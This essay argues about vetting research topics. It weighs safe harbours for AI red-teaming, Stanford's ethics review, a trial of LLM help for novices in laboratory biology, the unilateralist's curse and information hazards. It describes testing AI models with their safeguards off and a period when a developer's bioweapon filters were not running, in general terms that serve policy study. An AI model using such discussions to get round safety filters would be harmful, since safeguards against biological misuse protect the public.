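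Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

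The paper also describes a chilling effect. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a method, and some choose milder attacks because they are unsure how companies will react to more dangerous ones. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do such research, and Longpre and colleagues admit that the sample is skewed. It includes people with grievances against the companies but leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it could overstate or understate the problem.

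"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting systems, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not need anyone's approval before testing. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had followed the rules, and the company would not have the final say on whether they had acted in good faith. The promise would not protect them from criminal charges.

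The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is that the company will not suspend these researchers' accounts. This is harder to offer because a malicious user and a tester may type the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan did for access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could let suspended researchers appeal to an independent reviewer. A university that approved researchers would be responsible for any misuse of the access it approved, so it would fear blame in the same way that makes other reviewers too cautious.

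OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. A few months later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few companies had kept their 2023 promise to encourage outsiders to find flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

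HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. Companies can now adopt it instead of writing their own, but it protects researchers only when they test models from companies that have adopted it.

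### Is the developer a biased gatekeeper?

A developer that decides who may test its product has a conflict of interest, but a rule that delays disclosure can make it more willing to allow testing. Suppose an outside test has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would be worth 10 to users and 2 to the company, but bad publicity would cost the company 4. On average, the test is worth 3 to users but costs the company 0.6, so the company would prefer to refuse it. If the tester agrees to wait 90 days before publishing, and the publicity then costs the company only 1, the company gains 0.3 on average and should allow the test.

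The best evidence of this bias involves copyright. Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over research into copyright problems, and that Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation. Showing that an image generator copies film stills could not cause mass harm, so a company that restricts such research is probably protecting itself from lawsuits.

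The evidence of favouritism is weaker. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, and some applicants never heard back. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because there were too few staff to handle the applications. They also found that OpenAI often did not enforce its terms strictly. Companies have good reason to keep some control, because a programme that let in anyone who claimed to be a researcher would also let in criminals.

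Like a funder that oversees its own projects, a company that approves its own work is more likely to be too lenient, because it needs test results before it can release a product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that the company disclosed in an August 2026 report. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those contractor chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. An outside inspector might have noticed sooner, though the gap does not show that Anthropic left the filters off to save money or time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now lists preventing dangerous use inside the company among its goals.

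A tester with no commercial interest can still be careless about containment. The AI Security Institute had no product to sell, but one of its tests reached the live internet. An independent tester may also know less than the developer about what the model can do.

It would therefore make sense for the developer to set the same containment conditions for everyone and for an independent body to decide who gets access. Publishing the conditions would also help researchers predict whether they would get access. A company could still set conditions so expensive that only researchers close to it could meet them, so the independent body would need some power to challenge those conditions.

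### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Much AI research at universities falls outside the ethics committee's remit. Some projects are therefore first reviewed for their effects on society when the researchers submit a paper to a conference, after they have done the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds, and that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023.

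At Stanford, researchers in an AI grant programme must complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who created the review for the programme, describe it in *ESR*. Applicants write a short statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. If the programme wants to fund the project, at least two academics from different fields read the proposal and the statement. They can accept the plan, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend refusal. The programme makes the final decision on funding.

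In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and three of the ten needed more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. The reviewers raised ethical issues that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 small proposals. One team planned a device to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The panel supported the project after the team promised to explain the device's privacy protections in every paper about it.

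Of the 35 researchers who led the smaller projects, 23 answered a survey. The review had influenced their project's design for 58% of them. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those who had not been asked for changes would do so only if required. Bernstein and colleagues report that one interviewee had changed the main research question to put privacy first. A panel can therefore change a topic without refusing anything, although this researcher thought the new approach was better.

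Bernstein and colleagues evaluated their own programme and did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few participants had applied for the grant partly because of the review. Anyone the review deterred from applying would not appear in the survey.

By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects. In one, researchers wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They consulted government officials, companies and other scientists but found the existing guidance inadequate, so they voluntarily returned to the panel for more advice. The panel then developed a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

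Stanford (2023) reported that other parts of the university were exploring the review and that several large technology companies were using it as a model. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, still requires the review. Applicants write a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendations are among the selection criteria.

This review avoids some of the usual objections to topic pre-approval. The panel turned down none of the first 41 proposals, the statement takes little time to write, and a researcher who is refused can look for money elsewhere. In the earlier inequality, f and c are small, so the review could be worthwhile even if it prevents little harm. But nobody knows how many dangerous projects it would catch. The Stanford panel mostly deals with risks such as bias and surveillance, and its first-year record is little evidence of how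 it would handle a project that could help someone start an epidemic.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious hazard in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help people with little laboratory experience learn skills used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. LLMs do well in written biology tests, but these tests cannot show whether a beginner could do the work by hand.

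In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked on five laboratory tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, without human guidance, each attending up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so someone who completed all five would not have made anything dangerous. An ethics committee approved the study. The researchers also consulted an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security on the design, and the board assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. These reviews covered the participants, the method and the publication, but neither body formally decided whether anyone should study the topic.

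On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with LLMs succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant either. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

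The result is less reassuring than it may seem, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have released more capable ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

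The laboratory trial still provided information that other methods had not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who had seen only that result might have expected a large effect in the laboratory too. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with LLMs and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks, but they were wrong about both groups. A reviewer who shared their expectations might have refused the trial because the answer seemed obvious, which supports the objection that reviewers cannot foresee the value of research.

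The trial also shows how hard it is to keep the industry out of such reviews. Two of the ten advisory board members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, so the industry had a say in whether to publish a study of its own products. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers fixed their main analysis before they learned who had used LLMs, so neither group could easily have steered the result. But fixing the analysis in advance does not stop a board from withholding a study. If LLMs had helped a great deal, the board's safety reasons and the developers' commercial reasons for keeping the details secret would both have been stronger.

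## Does the case against vetting apply to hazardous technical knowledge?

Critics and defenders of topic pre-approval both appeal to consistency. A critic may argue that because a panel cannot foresee a topic's value and its members are biased, it should not vet any research, even on dangerous pathogens. A defender may argue that if a panel can refuse a study that might help someone start an epidemic, it can refuse any study that might do harm, including one on a contested social question.

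These two claims are logically equivalent. Both assume that hazardous research does not differ from other research in any important way, so one relevant difference is enough to block both. Four differences might qualify: nobody can take back a published method, many people may be able to act alone, the losses may be extreme, and some approvals open access that nobody had before. These differences affect how much harm follows if nobody reviews the work, or how much freedom the review takes away, but they don't make reviewers wiser or fairer.

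### Nobody can recall a published method

Wrongly allowing someone to publish a way to make a virus more transmissible is harder to reverse than wrongly refusing a study. A government can approve the refused study the next year, but readers will keep their copies of a published article even if the journal deletes it at the government's request.

A panel can therefore gain a lot by waiting. Suppose 1% of projects are harmful and nobody can yet tell which. Under the earlier approval rule, permanently refusing every project is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful project (H) is more than 99 times the benefit of a good one (B). But if a two-year delay loses a tenth of the benefits, and by the end everyone knows which projects are harmful, delaying every project is worthwhile if H is more than about 10 times B.

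Delaying a decision helps only if people learn something while they wait. They did in the botulinum case, but Fredrickson complained that the restrictions on recombinant DNA held up the experiments needed to assess the risk. If nobody learns anything in two years, the panel has held up the research and faces the same decision again.

Refusing to approve research can also be irreversible. A linguist cannot wait ten years to record the last speakers of a language, and a virologist cannot take blood samples from an outbreak that has ended. False beliefs can last too, but critics can keep answering them, whereas criticism cannot stop a hazardous method from working. Caution about irreversible steps is therefore a reason to vet some hazardous research, but it gives much less support to vetting topics in general.

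### When many people can act alone

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, even if none of them is selfish or malicious.

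Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out and publish a study that would do more harm than good. Each wants to serve the public, but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each laboratory would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues give a more general model. Each of N actors estimates the value of a project as its true value V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead with a harmful project is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of five does so 58% of the time. With V at −3, the chance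 that at least one of five goes ahead is below 1%. Almost everyone will turn down an obviously disastrous project, so the curse is mainly a problem for projects whose harm is easy to miss or dispute.

The chance of wrongly refusing a good project also grows with the number of people who can each block it. If five successive reviewers each wrongly refuse 10% of good projects, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of good projects. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Under the 2026 American policy, a study like the virologist's drug tests has to satisfy five reviewers: a university committee, an official who certifies the application, NIH's scientific reviewers, the federal panel, and finally NIH itself.

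The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations in which either of two people can approve a project with organisations in which both must. The former accept more bad projects and the latter reject more good ones. In the notation of the earlier approval rule, q is the share of harmful projects, and a reviewer catches a share s of those and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, requiring a second approval is worthwhile, if it costs nothing, when

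qs(1 − s)H > (1 − q)f(1 − f)B.

With q at 1%, s at 70% and f at 20%, adding a second reviewer is worthwhile only if H is more than about 75 times B. A single reviewer is worthwhile if H is more than 28 times B, so between those figures one reviewer is better than none or two. If H is 10,000 times B, it is worth having six reviewers, who would together refuse about 74% of the good projects. These figures also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently.

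In their 1984 working paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz wrote that the conditions favouring decentralised approval "appear to be more plausible". They were comparing economic systems. Much the same is probably true of ordinary research, but not of a study that could start an epidemic.

The curse assumes that people act on their own judgment without considering why others have held back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational people would consider those reasons. A scientist's decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, so she should think about what she can infer from the others' silence. Suppose a paper is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five scientists judges it correctly 75% of the time. If only one thinks it is good, she has a 1 in 28 chance of being right. But if everyone reasons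 like this and stays silent, she can no longer infer the others' opinions from their silence and has to fall back on her own.

In the stable solution for a group of 15 scientists, each one who likes the paper publishes it about 15% of the time. At least one of them will then publish a bad paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each followed her own opinion. Deciding together by majority vote reduces the risk much more than this careful individual reasoning does, to about 2%.

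Bostrom and colleagues also favour shared decisions when people cannot resolve their disagreement by talking. A scientist may still think the group is wrong as long as she accepts its decision, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They leave open who should get a vote. Scientists who thought a line of research too dangerous may never have learned how to do it, so a vote among those who can do the work would favour going ahead. There is also a case for including everyone the research could harm.

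A panel can help in a similar way. Suppose all ten laboratories must apply to one panel, which recognises the harmful study 70% of the time and gives every applicant the same answer. The chance that someone carries it out falls from 65% to about 20%. If only five of the laboratories are in the panel's country, the chance falls only to about 48%. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws create a new version of the curse between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the research is the most likely to allow it. Evans and colleagues still think that an imperfect control would be justified if the research could kill billions of people.

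The number of people who can act alone may also be growing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Nextgov, warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Malicious actors will not apply to a panel for approval, but the more people who could misuse a method, the worse it is if a well-meaning scientist publishes it.

The main argument on the other side is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the classified documents on the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites this admission against them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember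 than failures, and that scholars used to be so deferential that the curse may have corrected for their deference. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so there may be much less deference left to correct.

For most topics, the value of mavericks is a good reason to let people act alone, since others can criticise a bad idea and drop it. That reason is weaker when a single mistake could be both disastrous and permanent.

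### How extreme losses change the approval rule

Under the earlier rule, review is worthwhile if qsH > (1 − q)fB + c, where c is the burden of reviewing a project. This condition was hard to meet for ordinary harms. Now suppose that each harmful project does 10,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful ones, and that c is zero. The table shows how many good projects reviewers can wrongly reject before review does more harm than good.

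| Harmful share (q) | Harm prevented per project proposed | Review pays if f is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70B | any value |
| 0.1% | 7B | any value |
| 0.01% | 0.7B | 70% |
| 0.001% | 0.07B | 7% |
| One in a million | 0.007B | 0.7% |

When 1% of projects are harmful, even refusing every project does more good than harm, because per project it prevents harm of 100B and gives up less than B in benefits. The objection about foresight is then weak, because it hardly matters whether the panel can tell which projects are valuable.

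When only one project in a million is harmful, reviewers have to be very accurate. Assuming, as before, that scores follow bell curves, they would need an area under the curve of about 0.98 to catch 70% of harmful projects while wrongly rejecting only 0.7% of good ones. Fang and colleagues found an area of 0.54 for NIH scores as predictors of later citations. Danger may be easier to recognise than future citations, but no known evidence suggests that a panel could reach 0.98 across all of science.

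A better solution is to review fewer projects. Suppose that one project in a million is harmful and belongs to a clearly defined category of 100, such as experiments meant to make a deadly virus spread more easily. Within that category q, the share of projects that are harmful, is 1%, and a panel that wrongly rejects 20% of good projects will lose about 20 of them. If it reviewed all million projects with the same accuracy, it would lose about 200,000. The harmful project does as much damage as losing 10,000 good ones, so only the narrow review is worthwhile.

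Large losses can therefore justify vetting a narrow category of topics without justifying vetting them all. But the rule can also make it too easy to refuse research. A minister who wants to stop an embarrassing survey could claim a one in 10,000 chance that it would start a civil war, and put the harm at 10,000B. According to the table, review would then be justified even if the panel wrongly rejected more than half of all good surveys. Evans and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments routinely defend censorship by claiming that speech is dangerous, and that simply comparing harms and benefits permits censorship whenever the regulator judges the harms to be greater. A panel should therefore have to explain, step by step, how the research would lead to the disaster, and convince people who do not share the government's politics.

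### Opening a closed system and restricting an open subject

A locksmith needs a bank's permission to test its vault, and nobody thinks this restricts the study of locks. Authorised red-teaming is similar. If an AI developer refuses to give a researcher access to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, she can still do everything she could do before she asked.

A sociologist who wants to study trust between neighbours can usually begin without getting her topic approved. A panel that vetted topics would take that freedom away from every sociologist, including those whose studies it approved.

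A researcher who wants access to a closed model should have to explain why she needs it and how she will contain the test, whereas a panel that wants to restrict an open subject should have to explain why the restriction is necessary. Defenders of vetting therefore can't use developers' authority over red-team tests to justify letting a panel decide what sociologists study, and critics can't use scholars' freedom to choose their own topics to claim a right to use a company's unreleased model.

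The distinction is weaker once a model is on sale. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people but forbids independent tests in its terms of service is restricting something it has already opened to the public. An owner might also keep something closed for a bad reason, such as hiding a defect.

Pathogen research falls somewhere in between. The American policy only withholds public money, but until recently scientists could get that money for some of this work. The U.S. government also plans to have a working group explore further measures, including regulation or legislation, that could cover privately funded research. A law forbidding the work would take away a liberty in the full sense.

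When the risks are similar, requiring approval for a red-team test needs less justification than requiring it for a scholar's topic, because the test depends on a new permission and the scholar is using an old freedom. This difference does not show which studies are safe. As someone who counts only consequences may point out, an epidemic kills just as many people in either case.

### Reasons that nobody can check

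If a panel's reasons for refusing a study are too dangerous to publish, the public cannot tell whether the panel objected to the study's danger or to its likely conclusion. The case for secrecy grows stronger as the supposed harm grows more extreme, so a false claim about a catastrophe is harder to expose than one about a minor risk.

Secrecy can hide approvals as well as refusals. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that before the 2026 policy, the federal review panel met in secret, and outside the process only the government's biosecurity advisers and a few members of Congress knew who was on it. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on this issue, but others made similar complaints. KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion* describes a *Washington Post* article in which Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby,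 who directs a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins, argued that the public should have a say in such decisions. Harvard Chan School's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses* reports their complaint that the government did not confirm it was funding two groups' bird flu experiments until a reporter found out.

People who keep secrets also benefit from secrecy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they naturally see publication as a threat.

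Besides showing its reasons to an auditor with security clearance, a panel could set a date for publishing them and need a separate body's approval to postpone it. That would work well for a danger that a new treatment might remove, though some reasons would have to stay secret for decades. The reasons for refusing a survey on a social question would rarely need to be secret, because explaining why its conclusion might cause trouble does not give anyone a weapon. A panel that wanted to keep those reasons secret would deserve particular suspicion.

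### From instructions to whole topics

The case for vetting is strongest for usable instructions, but it can be extended to general ideas and then to whole subjects. Bostrom's types of information hazard show how. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts are most dangerous.

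Suppose the virologist has found how to make bird flu more transmissible. A rule against data hazards would restrict the sequence of the altered virus, but she could still describe the danger. A rule against idea hazards might also stop her from reporting that the virus can change in this way. A rule against attention hazards could stop a health official from arguing in public that the country is unprepared for bird flu, and the government would then be restricting political debate to keep a laboratory method secret.

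Bostrom also includes a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new capabilities that turn out badly. He points out that even medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality could cause harm through overpopulation. If every such hazard justified a panel, nearly all research would need one. Bostrom does not propose this, and writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He adds that a society can choose to invest less in some knowledge without banning it.

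Gatekeepers may widen a category for honest reasons. In 2017 scientists synthesised horsepox, and critics said the work showed a way to make smallpox. Evans and colleagues note that horsepox was not on the American list of dangerous agents. Each time a narrow rule misses a serious hazard, people will ask for a broader one.

Broader rules also have drawbacks. Bostrom notes that censorship can make a book more popular. He also describes a signalling hazard, in which good researchers avoid a subject because working on it would harm their reputation. A panel that marked a subject as suspect could have the same effect. Finally, he warns of a norm hazard, in which each convenient exception may weaken the habit of seeking and reporting the truth, a habit that is easier to damage than to repair.

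A panel that approves topics has trouble blocking only usable instructions, because it decides before anyone knows what the research will produce. It could refuse a topic only when the work is likely to yield a directly usable method and the rest of the knowledge can't be gained without producing that method. If a safer study would answer most of the question, the panel should allow it. The panel should not refuse research merely because the results might make people worry about a danger or change how they vote.

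### Knowledge that defenders need

A sequence that would help a terrorist make a virus may also help a health agency recognise it. Evans and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict such information to people who need it to develop protection. They point out that scientists already do productive classified research, and that employers can offer them good salaries, unusual equipment and problems nobody else is allowed to study. In 2014 the biologist Richard Ebright told Congress that the United States should cut its roughly 1,500 high-containment laboratories to between 25 and 50. Concentrating the most dangerous work in a few places would make the results easier to control and reduce the number of places where an accident could happen.

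Limiting access still has drawbacks. Scientists may lose public credit for a discovery or the chance to patent it. Evans and colleagues cite the argument that secrecy about nuclear research held back civilian nuclear power, because only people working on national security, or firms large enough to afford the clearances, could use the information. They think restricting a small class of biology experiments would do less damage than restricting a whole discipline.

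Defenders are also hard to identify. A vaccine company will apply for access if it knows that the result exists and why it is useful, but a chemist who could have found a treatment by accident will not, because she does not know the result is relevant to her. The objection about foresight applies here too, because the people who distribute the knowledge must predict who could use it.

The more people have access, the more likely someone is to release the information. If each person independently has a 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. The unilateralist's curse applies again among those with access, since each may sincerely decide that the public ought to know. A panel has to balance this risk against the chance that someone it excludes would have found the vaccine.

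### Three proposals

Suppose that three proposals arrive in the same week.

In the first case, a sociologist wants to ask 5,000 residents whether immigration has made them trust their neighbours less. Opponents fear that politicians will use the results against immigrants. The opponents might claim that one in ten such surveys does harm equal to five times the benefit of a good survey. If a panel caught 70% of the harmful surveys and wrongly rejected 20% of the others, the approval rule would favour vetting, because H would only have to be 2.6 times B.

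But reviewers would probably disagree about which results were harmful, and their answers would depend partly on their politics. If the reviewers did no better than chance, H would have to be 9 times B. Other scholars could also criticise the survey or run a better one. The panel would also be restricting a freedom that sociologists already have. An ethics committee should make sure that the residents consent and that nobody can identify them, but no panel should decide whether the sociologist may ask the question.

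The second proposal is the laboratory half of the virologist's bird flu study. Evans and colleagues estimated that a pandemic could kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people. They also note that the airborne strains from the 2011 experiments were less deadly than the natural one, at least in ferrets. The top of their range is 80 times the bottom, so if the top corresponds to 10,000B, the bottom corresponds to 125B. Even the bottom figure would justify refusing every such study if 1% of them led to a pandemic. If only 0.1% did, that figure would not justify a panel with the accuracy assumed here, because H would have to be about 285 times B.

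The decision depends on a risk per study that experts dispute. But a mistake could be irreversible, other laboratories could repeat the work from a published method, and the category is narrow enough to define. This is a good case for an independent panel with the power to refuse. The virologist should first have to show why comparing natural viruses would not answer her question. If the panel refuses, a second body should see its full reasons.

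The third proposal comes from a university team that wants to test an unreleased AI model without its safeguards, to learn whether it would help beginners make a dangerous pathogen. A leaked record of the test could be hazardous. But refusing the test would leave the model just as capable, and its developer would know less about it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that releasing the model would lead to an epidemic, and the test would prevent half of those epidemics. The test's expected benefit, B, is then 2.5% of the harm of an epidemic. If the worst possible leak would cause an epidemic of the same size, H is only 40 times B, because a catastrophe could happen whether or not the test goes ahead.

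If 1% of such tests led to that leak, refusing all of them would not be worthwhile, because H would have to be more than 99 times B. A review that caught 70% of the dangerous tests and wrongly rejected 20% of the others would be worthwhile, because H would only have to be more than about 28 times B. The review could wrongly reject fewer tests by concentrating on containment, such as whether the model can reach the internet and who can read the transcripts. The developer has to authorise the test because the model is not public, but it should not be able to refuse on the grounds that the result might delay a profitable release. An independent body could settle disputes over such refusals and see the full results, while the team published its conclusion without the model's dangerous answers.
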